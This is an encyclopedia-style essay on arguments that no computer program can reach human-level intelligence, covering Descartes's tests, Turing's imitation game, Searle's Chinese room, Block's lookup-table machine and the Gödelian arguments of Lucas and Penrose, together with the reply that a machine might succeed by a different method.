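# Arguments that no computer program can emulate human intelligence, and the reply that a different method might have the same power

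## The argument and the reply, in outline

Since the early days of electronic computers, a number of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists have argued that no computer program will ever match human intelligence. They hold that human intelligence depends on something no program can reproduce, however sophisticated programs or fast computers become. Some point to an insight into mathematical truth, others to a feel for what matters in a situation or to the dynamics of a living brain. The usual reply is that a machine might lack this ingredient and still do what people do, by another method. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), though it is much older than computers.

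Whatever the ingredient, the argument has the same skeleton. Write F for the feature in question:

1. Human intelligence depends on F.
2. No program can reproduce F (the barrier premise).
3. Nothing that lacks F can reach human-level capability (the only-way premise).
4. So no program can reach human-level capability.

The conclusion follows from the barrier premise and the only-way premise alone, so line 1 is logically unnecessary. But it makes the only-way premise look obvious, because it is easy to mistake "people do it with F" for "it takes F to do it".

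A machine that can't do a job the way a person does may still be able to do the job, as dishwashers show. A person washing up relies on touch to find grease that the eyes miss. A dishwasher has no sense of touch, so it can't wash plates this way. It still gets them clean, because it sprays every surface for an hour with water and detergent too harsh for hands, and so doesn't need to locate the grease. To prove that dishwashers can't clean plates, someone would have to show that touch is the only way to get a plate clean, which is false. Touch may well be the only way to clean a pan with rice burnt onto the bottom. An argument that a machine can't do a particular job therefore has to show that the human method is the only one that works for that job.

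### Human-like and human-level

Intelligence is human-like if it works by the same processes as the human kind. A machine has human-level capability if it can do what people can do, about as well, by whatever process. Either can occur without the other. The Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s, was human-like by design: as Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, recounts, its makers watched how people prove theorems and wrote the program accordingly. It proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and A. N. Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and it was no use for anything but proofs. For the opposite case Rapaport quotes a thought experiment. Visitors from another planet impress everyone with their mathematics and poetry, and turn out to have nothing but churning gases where people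 have brains. (Gas might in principle go through the same steps as neurons, so the story proves less about method than it seems to. Still, few people would put off judging the mathematics until they had looked inside.)

AI research began with both aims. The 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name, starts from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to reproduce it. Towards the end, it sets a different task, which is to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. If the barrier premise is true, the conjecture is false, because F is a feature that no such description captures. But the barrier premise rules out the task only if the only-way premise is also true.

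The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artificial Intelligence* answers the complaint that computers are rigid and rule-bound while people are flexible. It replies that if machines differ from people in these respects, their thinking is to that extent not humanlike, but whether it can reach the human level remains open.

Another way to resist the argument is to deny the barrier premise. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that thinking is computation, in which case a computer could in principle reproduce all of it. Rapaport is more cautious. He argues that whether a program can compute something is a mathematical question, so only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of human thought is beyond programs, and no such proof has won general acceptance. This reply is independent of the reply that a different method might have the same power. Someone can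 accept the barrier premise, or grant it for the sake of argument, and still reject the conclusion because another method might work. But pointing out that nobody has ruled out another method falls far short of finding one.

### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a finite set of exact instructions that a digital computer can carry out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained the idea by comparing the machine to the clerks, then called "computers", who did calculations for a living. Such a clerk has a book of rules, no authority to depart from it, and as much paper as the work requires. In a digital computer, a store replaces the book and the paper, an executive unit performs the individual operations, and a control makes sure the machine follows the instructions in the right order.

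In a 1936 paper, Turing had already reduced the clerk's work to a few basic operations. A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of internal conditions. A fixed table lists the actions to take for each combination of condition and symbol, which can include writing or erasing a symbol, moving one square left or right, and changing to another condition. Two entries are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. The machine moves right if the square holds a stroke, and writes a stroke and stops if the square is blank. If it starts at the left end of a row of seven strokes, it moves right to the first blank square and writes an eighth.

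According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is widely accepted that Turing machines can carry out any procedure that works by rote. This view is called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who had arrived at the same class of procedures by a different method. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can do what any other Turing machine does if its tape contains a description of that machine's table. Ordinary computers are physical versions of this universal machine, with limited memory.

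So a barrier premise about programs, if true, covers every digital computer. Faster chips or a new circuit layout change how long a computer takes, but not what it can do in principle. The premise also covers neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems, which learn from examples. Nobody writes down the rules by which such a network answers a question. Training adjusts an enormous collection of numbers until the answers improve. But the procedures for adjusting and using the numbers both consist of exact instructions run on digital computers, so the premise still applies to a system described as "trained, not programmed". In 1950 Turing addressed the puzzle of how a machine's rules can change if they describe completely how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only humbler, more temporary rules, while the underlying rules of operation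 stay the same. He compared the underlying rules to the Constitution of the United States.

### From Descartes to the present arguments

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a real person. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* presents them in Massey's translation. The first is a test of language. Descartes could imagine a machine that utters apt words, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. He could not imagine one that arranges words in enough different ways to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone says to it, "as even the most stupid human beings can do". The second is a test of action. A machine might do several things as well as any person, or better, but it would flounder at others, which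 would reveal that it acts from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding.

Both tests rest on a claim about generality. Descartes wrote that reason is "a universal instrument" that can be used in every situation, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to contain enough arrangements for all the situations of life. Robert Stoothoff's translation, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, renders that phrase as impossible "for all practical purposes". Descartes was therefore making a judgement about how many arrangements a machine could hold, not offering a logical proof.

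This is the four-line argument with reason in the place of F, except that Descartes also supported the only-way premise. He considered whether a machine without reason could get by with one ready-made arrangement for each situation, and he rightly rejected that method because there are too many situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by McDermott (2014) for a look-up table, a list with a stored reply for every turn a conversation might take. For a conversation of just 50 exchanges, the number of entries would be a 1 followed by some 22,278 zeros, far more than the observable universe could hold.

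Descartes did not foresee a machine that reuses the same instructions on different material. Turing gives the example of a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning on his way to school. She can ask him each day, or she can pin up one notice in the hall that serves until the shoes are ready. Similarly, a table of sums for all pairs of numbers up to ten digits long would need a hundred billion billion entries, while the rules of column addition fit on a page and work for longer numbers too. A finite program can therefore handle an unlimited variety of cases. Descartes's doubt still applies to the harder question of whether any program of manageable size can handle the variety of situations that arise in life.

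His action test also contains a sensible warning about the phrase "human-level". He observed that a clock made of wheels and springs measures time more exactly than people do, and that some animals outdo people in particular actions. He took neither fact as a sign of mind, since a creature with more reason than ours would do better at everything. We can keep this standard whatever we make of his conclusions about minds. Human-level capability depends on the range of things a system can do, so a single superhuman feat does not establish it.

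Descartes had wanted a language test that machines would fail, as proof that they lack reason, but Turing's paper of 1950 proposed one that would count in a machine's favour if it passed. (Archival evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Abramson, indicates that Turing knew of Descartes's test.) In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing proposed to replace the question whether machines can think with the question whether any imaginable digital computer would do well in this game. Failure would settle little, because a machine at least as clever as people might be bad at passing for one of them in conversation, and Turing himself allowed that a machine might think very differently from a person.

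Turing also considered nine objections, two of which anticipate later arguments. One is that mathematical logic sets limits on machines that don't apply to people, and the other is that no set of rules could lay down what a person should do in every circumstance. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 developed the mathematical objection, arguing from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel that people can know mathematical truths that a given program cannot prove. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticizing AI in 1965 and extended his criticism in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that human understanding rests on intuition and on an unspoken background that formal rules cannot capture. Jobst Landgrebe, an entrepreneur in AI and biomedicine, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022)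 that intelligence comes from a complex system that no mathematics describes well enough for a computer to emulate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) condenses their case and states the only-way premise explicitly at the start.

### Why Searle's Chinese room is a different argument

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument against thinking computers, which is about whether they understand, not whether they can emulate human intelligence. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English for matching symbols to other symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that, as he supposes in *The Chinese Room*, are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He still does not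 understand a word of Chinese. A computer that runs the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle granted, at least for the sake of argument, that a program could perform like a person. His conclusion was about whether the program would understand anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, he accepted that computers can usefully mimic mental abilities, and he did not deny that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. A reader convinced by Searle can consistently expect programs to out-argue every living lawyer and still deny that they understand the law. Descartes held nearly the opposite view, because he was sure that a machine's performance would fall short of a person's.

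If anything, Searle's room is awkward for the version of the four-line argument in which F is understanding. The only-way premise is then that nothing without understanding can converse as well as a person, but the room, as Searle describes it, converses that well without understanding. The room is imaginary, and a defender of the premise can answer that nobody could ever write such a rule book. That may be true, but Searle's argument doesn't show it.

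The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly separates objections to AI that allege some failure of behaviour from those that allege a missing inner life. Only the first kind can be tested by observing what a machine does. A program that could do what people do, about as well and across the same range, would refute line 4 whether or not it was conscious. At least one of the two premises that yield line 4 would then be false, though we could not tell which from the program's success alone.

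## What it means to emulate a mind, and what "impossible" means

In the barrier premise, that no program can reproduce F, both "reproduce" and "can" are ambiguous. Someone who thinks that no program can reproduce a doctor's judgement may mean that none can follow the steps the doctor takes to reach a diagnosis, or that none can reach the same diagnoses. And "can't" may mean that a mathematical proof rules it out, or only that nobody has managed it so far. It is easy to give evidence for the weaker claim and then draw a conclusion that needs the stronger one.

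### Same answers, same steps

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) treats an agent's behaviour as a function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. One agent simulates another if it computes the same function, by whatever means. It emulates the other if it also uses the same algorithm (step-by-step procedure) and perhaps even the same arrangement of data.

To multiply 47 by 36, most people learn at school to work out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410 and add the results, which gives 1,692. A much older method requires only halving, doubling and adding. You write 36 and 47 at the top of two columns. You then keep halving the left-hand number, ignoring remainders, until you reach 1, and double the right-hand number each time. The left column runs 36, 18, 9, 4, 2, 1 and the right column 47, 94, 188, 376, 752, 1,504. Finally, you add the right-hand numbers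 that stand next to an odd number, which are 188 and 1,504, and again get 1,692.

The methods agree for every pair of positive whole numbers, so a clerk who uses one of them simulates a clerk who uses the other. But neither clerk emulates the other, because the school method's 282 and 1,410 never appear in the doubling columns. Someone who saw only correct answers couldn't tell the clerks apart. Their mistakes might reveal which method each uses, since misremembering 7 × 6 will cause an error in the school method but not in doubling.

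Many cases fall in between. A clerk who multiplies by 30 first and then by 6 uses almost the school method, and it would be pedantic to call this a different algorithm. Rapaport describes a spectrum, with mere agreement in outputs at one end and identical procedures at the other. He puts Turing's universal machine at the emulation end because it carries out another machine's own instructions, rather than different ones that would give the same results. But the universal machine also has to take extra steps to find each instruction and keep its place. "The same inner steps" therefore means the same at some chosen level of detail. For a mind, that level might be the steps of a person's reasoning, the firing of neurons or the movements of molecules. Even if no program could keep track of the molecules, one might still be able to go through the reasoning.

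Not all writers use "emulation" and "simulation" this way. Landgrebe and Smith define an emulation as one entity's imitation of another's behaviour, which sounds like what this report calls simulation. Rapaport takes them to mean an imitation that includes what happens between input and output, and their demand for a mathematical model of the human neurocognitive system suggests he is right.

Human-level capability is an even looser standard than simulation. A program that simulated a particular translator would reproduce her translations word for word, including her mistakes. A program that matched her ability would only have to produce translations about as good as hers. Rapaport reports his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro's remark that human-level intelligence covers a range, and an artificial system only has to fall within it.

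### Copying a person and making a new one

Copying one particular system is also different from making a new system of the same type. To predict where a hurricane will hit the coast, forecasters need a model of that particular hurricane. They have to give the model measurements of the storm, and small errors in the measurements can grow into large errors in the forecast. Simulating a realistic hurricane is easier, because the simulated storm has to form, move and die away as hurricanes do but doesn't have to follow the track of a real one.

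People who hope to live on as programs need copies of themselves, but an engineer who wants a machine with human-level capability doesn't need to copy anyone. If a person's brain is so sensitive to small disturbances that nobody could predict what she will say next month, that rules out a program that says exactly what she will say, but not one that talks as sensibly as she does. Critics have found this gap in Landgrebe and Smith's argument.

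The easier job may still be impossible. Modeling any hurricane at all requires reasonably good equations for air, water and heat, and there may be no comparable equations for thought. But a defender of the barrier premise has to show that the easier job is impossible, and the difficulty of copying an individual doesn't show that.

### Four meanings of "no program can"

In its strongest sense, "no program can do this" means that the task is uncomputable, so a program for it would involve a logical contradiction. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H always gets this right, for any program and any input. It would then be easy to write another program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H's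 answer is "it stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if the answer is "it runs for ever", D stops. Suppose D is now given its own text. If H's answer is that D stops, D runs for ever, and if H's answer is that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong in either case, so a program that always gets the answer right cannot exist.

No amount of speed, memory or ingenuity can get around this proof, and Rapaport treats it as the model for any claim that some part of thought is beyond computation. Programs can still determine whether many other programs halt. People have an advantage over machines here only if they can solve the halting problem or something like it. Lucas and Penrose use Gödel's theorem to argue that people have an advantage of this kind.

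A task can also be computable but intractable, which means that as the problem grows, the time or memory required soon exceeds what is available. For example, a program can find a salesman's shortest round trip through a number of cities by trying every order and keeping the best. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion round trips, and a computer that checks a billion of them every second would take about two years. With 30 cities it would take about 140 trillion years, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about two more cities in the same time.

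But a problem is intractable only if every method of solving it is too slow, including methods cleverer than trying every order. The claim that the salesman's problem is intractable depends on P ≠ NP, an assumption that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. Even if the claim is true, it applies only to finding exact solutions to every case as the number of cities grows. Rapaport points out that we can solve some versions of the problem, and a route that is nearly the shortest is good enough for a real salesman.

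Some programs would be small and fast, but nobody could learn them from the available data. An encryption program with the right key can scramble a message instantly. But if the cipher is good, someone could study a million messages alongside their scrambled versions and, as far as anyone knows, still have no practical way to work out the key. In other cases the data don't exist. Nobody recorded conversations in Caesar's Rome, so no program can learn the accent from recordings. Some cognitive scientists claim to have proved that it is also infeasible to learn from examples how to behave like a person. But these barriers rule out only one way of getting a program. Someone who already has the encryption key, for example, can put it in the program without having to learn it from examples.

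Finally, "no program can" may mean only that nobody knows how to write one. Rapaport calls this an "Epistemic Cannot", as opposed to a "Logical Cannot", and objects that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical kind on evidence for the epistemic kind. He notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, which their descendants invented. Not knowing a method is indeed poor evidence that none exists, but it is also no evidence that one does. Those ancestors could not have imagined a perpetual motion machine either, and it is impossible to build one.

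### A program that is only a list of answers

Uncomputability is the most permanent of these obstacles, but a barrier premise based on it rules out surprisingly little. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that shows why, although he designed it for another purpose. The machine uses a look-up table to hold a conversation.

Block starts from all the strings of sentences that people could type in an hour. Their number is enormous but finite, because keyboards have a limited number of keys and people type at a limited speed. A large and clever team goes through these strings and keeps the ones that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might answer everything as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores the results. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine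 finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. The interrogator types a reply, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth. This continues until the hour is up.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) says in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the table has to store pauses as well as words, because Aunt Bertha would presumably need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He adds that the test needs a time limit fixed in advance and interrogators who can't compare notes, since they might notice that the same remarks always get the same replies.

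Block wanted to show that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent. His machine behaves impeccably but has, he says, "the intelligence of a toaster". Whether or not he is right, the machine runs a program, because a program can contain any finite list of inputs and outputs, whatever originally produced the outputs.

This is true even of the halting problem. There are finitely many programs that take no input and are at most 1,000 characters long. Each either stops or doesn't, so there is a correct list of answers. A program that contains this list therefore exists in the mathematician's sense, although nobody knows how to work out the whole list. The proof about D only excludes a program that is right about all programs, however long they are.

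Suppose that Aunt Bertha's conversation depends on an insight that no program can reproduce. Her replies to everything that anyone could type to her in an hour still form a finite list, so they are computable. The table simulates her for an hour without emulating her. Block extends the argument from typing to everything a person perceives and does. If a creature's eyes pass on pictures made of a finite number of dots, each black or white, it can see only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. He thinks that people would behave the same if they saw this way, provided the dots were fine enough. A robot with a big enough table could then have every behavioural capacity that people have.

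Uncomputability alone can't prevent a program from matching human behaviour over any bounded time. A defender of uncomputability may object that an hour is arbitrary and that the table fails as soon as the conversation runs over, but the team could have prepared for a longer conversation, and people have time limits too. Block observes that few people could keep going for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred. Human understanding may have no limit in itself and be cut short only by death, boredom and forgetfulness. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky say this about our ability to understand sentences, and Block is happy to grant it. But an advantage over programs that would appear only in people who never die or forget anything doesn't stop a machine from matching actual people.

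### What the table would cost

The problem with this table, as with any look-up table for conversation, is its size. There are about 10^1431 possible messages of 1,000 characters using only the 26 letters and the space, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most of these messages are gibberish, but the table must include replies to them too.

The number of possible conversations is enormous even if only meaningful sentences are counted. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, based partly on a figure he calls arbitrary. An hour's conversation of a hundred such sentences could then go in 10^1500 ways. He replies that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so his machine only has to be logically possible. He also suggests ways to reduce the number, such as keeping the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or having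 the machine complain that the test is tedious, as many people would. But he concedes that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a table could cover. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, a deliberately low figure that favours the table. (A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question.) That comes to about 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles every 0.06 seconds. If the table needs at least one bit of storage for each possible conversation, a store of N bits lasts for

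T = log₂ N ÷ 16.7 seconds.

Because of the logarithm, doubling the store adds only 0.06 seconds to the conversation. Shieber first allows a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres long, far smaller than an atom. He then tightens these assumptions. An answer from the far side of the universe would arrive billions of years late, so the store can't be larger than the distance signals can cross during the conversation. Work in quantum gravity also suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume.

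| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| Size of the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Same density, small enough for signals to arrive in time | about 27 seconds |
| Small enough for signals, with the surface-area limit | about 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a million million bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

At the assumed speed, 5.6 seconds is enough for about 19 words. People type more slowly than they speak, so a typed conversation could last longer, but it would contain hardly any more words. Making the universe ten times as old, and correspondingly larger, would add 0.6 seconds to the first figure. Shieber concludes that such a short exchange would not count as a Turing test.

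His bound applies to a table that covers everything an interrogator might say, but not to what Block calls a hybrid, which stores a modest number of conversations and uses tricks for everything else. Block takes the tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s, a program of about two hundred lines that picks out a word like "father" and responds with a stock question about fathers. It fooled some people for a while, though rarely anyone who set out to test it. We can't tell from the size of the universe whether a cleverer program with better tricks could survive an hour of determined questioning.

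### Compact enough to run, and possible to find

If a machine can converse sensibly for an hour with an interrogator who may ask anything, it must generate its replies from something far smaller than a list of all possible conversations. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) proposed making this part of the standard for intelligence. A system should be able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and its storage should not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber calls a program that meets the second condition compact.

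Games show how much compactness matters. A table of best moves works well for noughts and crosses, but for chess it would need an entry for each of some 10^40 legal positions (Pruss 2024). Chess programs instead calculate moves from the position on the board, and they have beaten the best human players for decades. Turing expected something similar for conversation. According to Pruss, he guessed that a machine could do well in the imitation game with 10^9 bits of memory, or 125 megabytes, which is less than many phone apps take up. His guess shows that he did not have a table in mind.

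A program doesn't have to avoid exponential growth altogether to emulate a mind. Block points out that our own minds may use methods that need exponentially more computation as problems get larger, and that these methods may work for us because the problems we face are small enough. A program could do the same. A proof that some mental task is intractable in general would therefore not settle whether a program can handle it at the scale people do.

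We know that something compact can hold a human conversation, because a brain fits inside a skull and answers within seconds. The barrier premise casts doubt on whether a compact program can do the same. Block sketches one candidate, a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what your fingers would type. This avoids a combinatorial explosion, since the second hour of conversation takes about as much calculation as the first. But he admits that the calculation may be beyond any computer, even if God supplied the particles' starting positions, which nobody could otherwise obtain.

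So a program might be compact and still be useless to us because we could never find it. Block's table is even harder to obtain, since someone has to fill it with sensible replies. His team of writers could in principle do so, and McDermott suggests that a computer could generate the table from a working model of a mind. Either way, the ability to converse has to exist before the table does, so the table can't help anyone build the first machine with that ability.

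The serious questions are therefore whether any program with human-level capability is small enough to run on a computer we could build, and whether we could write or train such a program.

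## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose argue that programs face an obstacle to human-level capability that does not depend on how large a program is or how hard it is to find. In their version of the four-line argument, F is the ability to see that certain mathematical statements are true. If they are right, every program lacks part of this ability, however much memory it uses.

### What Gödel proved

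A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for arithmetic, has axioms such as x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a clerk who doesn't know what the symbols mean can check it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements.

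In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system S capable of simple arithmetic has some arithmetical statement that can be neither proved nor disproved in S. He gave every statement and proof in S a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. The claim that one list of symbols proves another then becomes a claim about two numbers, which can be checked by calculation in S. With these codes Gödel wrote an arithmetical statement, G, that is true if and only if S has no proof of G.

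Suppose S did have a proof of G. Since checking a proof is only calculation, S could then also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true. If S is also sound, it can't disprove G either. (The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, notes that J. Barkley Rosser later found a different statement for which consistency alone is enough.)

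G is equivalent to the statement that a certain computation, the search for a proof of G, never stops. Penrose calls statements of this kind P-sentences. Some are of ordinary mathematical interest. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a P-sentence because a program could test the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception.

### Lucas's argument against mechanism

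Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to attack mechanism, the view that a mind is a kind of machine. His argument runs as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. If we write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules, the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system S.
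2. If S is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that the machine can't produce as true.
3. We can follow Gödel's reasoning from outside S and see that G is true.
4. We can therefore do something that the machine can't, so our minds are not that machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any other machine.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a Gödel statement of its own, and so does the system after that. Adding an operation that supplies these statements endlessly doesn't help either, because a finite rule generates the whole series, and the system that includes this rule still has a Gödel statement. Lucas also allows the machine to choose at random between permitted steps, since any result will still be a theorem of S. The argument also applies to a trained neural network. A program could list every arithmetical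 statement the network would ever assert, so some formal system has those statements and their consequences as its theorems.

Turing had already objected that such a victory is a "petty triumph" over one machine, and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to, because a model of the mind has to be one particular machine. He saw the dispute as a game in which the mechanist names any machine he likes as that model, and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

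### How we would know that S is consistent

The weak point is the claim that we can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that too. We can conclude that G itself is true, and so have an advantage over the machine, only if we know that S is consistent. S can't prove this, because according to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

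Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf concluded that a person might be a Turing machine and be unable to find out which one. Koellner calls Benacerraf's criticism of Lucas influential.

We may well know that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but if a human mind is a program, the system that corresponds to it could be as complicated as a brain. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that its "rules of inference" might be as intricate as the workings of a neural network, and that nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they lead to a contradiction. Logicians have misjudged far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege tried to base arithmetic on a few axioms that he took to be truths of logic, but they were inconsistent.

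Lucas answers that Gödel ruled out only a formal proof of consistency within the system. He says we can still argue informally that we are consistent, and that we have to assume it to think at all. But an assumption we can't do without may still be false, and his argument requires us to know that it is true.

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including G, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit it. Lucas objects that people contradict themselves by mistake, correct themselves when they notice, and don't go on to assert just anything. This is a fair description of people, but he also claims that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's results, which isn't true in general.

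A program can go through all possible programs in order and write down, for each, "this one never stops". Meanwhile, it runs the listed programs a few steps at a time and crosses out the entry for any that stops. It eventually crosses out every false entry and never crosses out a true one. The entries that stay forever include a Gödel statement for every consistent formal system, since each such statement amounts to the claim that some search never ends. No consistent formal system can prove all these entries. The program hasn't solved the halting problem, because no one can ever tell from the list which entries will stay. It also makes the same guess about every program, which makes it useless as a mathematician. But it shows that Gödel's theorem applies to machines whose assertions are final, and not in the same way to machines that can retract them.

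Before Lucas wrote, Turing had observed in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* that the argument from Gödel's theorem depends on the machine making no errors. He added that "this is not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in Ammon, 2009, *Beyond Turing Machines*).

### Penrose's stronger version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose first argued for a more careful conclusion, that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using "a knowably sound algorithm". Chalmers thinks this is correct, but mathematicians might still run a sound program without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of the book, accepted that this is logically possible but called it far-fetched. Such a program would have to handle mathematics that goes beyond the usual axioms of set theory, which our remote ancestors had no use for. He thinks natural selection favoured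 a general ability to understand, which mathematicians now apply to new material. That is plausible, but the general ability might itself be a program.

Penrose's second argument in the book was meant to exclude the unrecognized program altogether. A mathematician considers a system S and supposes, for the sake of argument, "I am S", meaning that S contains every method of proof open to human beings. He then reasons:

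1. If I am S, then S is sound, because methods of proof lead only to truths.
2. Let S⁺ be S with the extra axiom "I am S". If I am S, the extra axiom is true, so S⁺ is sound too.
3. S⁺ therefore can't prove its own Gödel statement, G⁺, and G⁺ is true.
4. But I have just deduced G⁺ from the supposition that I am S. If S contains all my methods of proof, S⁺ can make the same deduction, and so can prove G⁺.
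5. This is a contradiction, so I am not S.

This improves on Lucas's argument because the mathematician no longer has to examine S to see that it is consistent. He infers that S is sound from the supposition that he is S. Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws in earlier versions, but he found a deeper one in the mathematician's certainty that his own reasoning is sound.

Chalmers's objection, which he credits largely to Daryl McCullough, can be explained with a sentence of McCullough's that Penrose quotes: "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose held it as an unassailable belief, it would be false. So if he is unassailably certain that all his unassailable beliefs are true, he can deduce that he doesn't hold this one, and therefore that it is true. But he has now reached it by reasoning he regards as unassailable, so he does hold it, and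 it is false. The contradiction arises whether Penrose thinks with a computer, with quantum effects or with an immaterial soul. Chalmers concludes that the contradiction in Penrose's argument comes from the certainty about oneself, not from the supposition that one is a program.

Penrose replied that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction if it limits that trust to P-sentences. This excludes McCullough's sentence, which is about someone's beliefs and not about whether a computation stops. But Penrose's own argument also has to reason about "I am S", about what human beings can prove and about truth, none of which are P-sentences. Whether the argument is valid depends on the rules for reasoning about these things, and careless rules about truth lead to paradoxes like "this sentence is false".

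Logicians have since tried to write down suitable rules. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructed a system called DTK and found that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Penrose's strategy does work in a different theory, but only because of a feature that the paper calls pathological. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends two steps that Koellner rejects as legitimate when the formulas are interpreted as arithmetical ones, but it still finds the argument partly inconclusive.

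### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel believed that the human mind is not a machine, but he didn't think his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture he claimed only that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical questions that the human mind could never settle, or both. He was talking about an idealized mind that has unlimited time and makes no mistakes.

The argument for this either-or claim starts by supposing that the idealized mind proves exactly the same arithmetical statements as some program, and that all of them are true. These statements are the theorems of a formal system S, so there is a true statement G that S can't prove. The mind can't prove G, since it proves nothing that S doesn't, and it can't disprove G, since G is true. So if a program matches the mind, there is a question that the mind can never answer.

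Gödel called the either-or claim a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner largely agrees. He sets out a framework called EAT, which has axioms for truth, for proof in a formal system and for proof by an idealized mind. The either-or claim is provable in EAT, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that its first alternative, that no machine matches the mind, is not. EAT's axioms seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, so they would both need a further assumption to reach their conclusion. Koellner also shows that neither alternative can be proved or refuted in DTK, the system built for Penrose's later argument, even with stronger principles about what the mind can prove.

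These results don't favour the mechanist, since they leave open whether Gödel was right about the mind. He hoped for a proof once someone had resolved the paradoxes about concepts such as truth. But using his theorem as the barrier premise requires the first alternative, not just the either-or claim.

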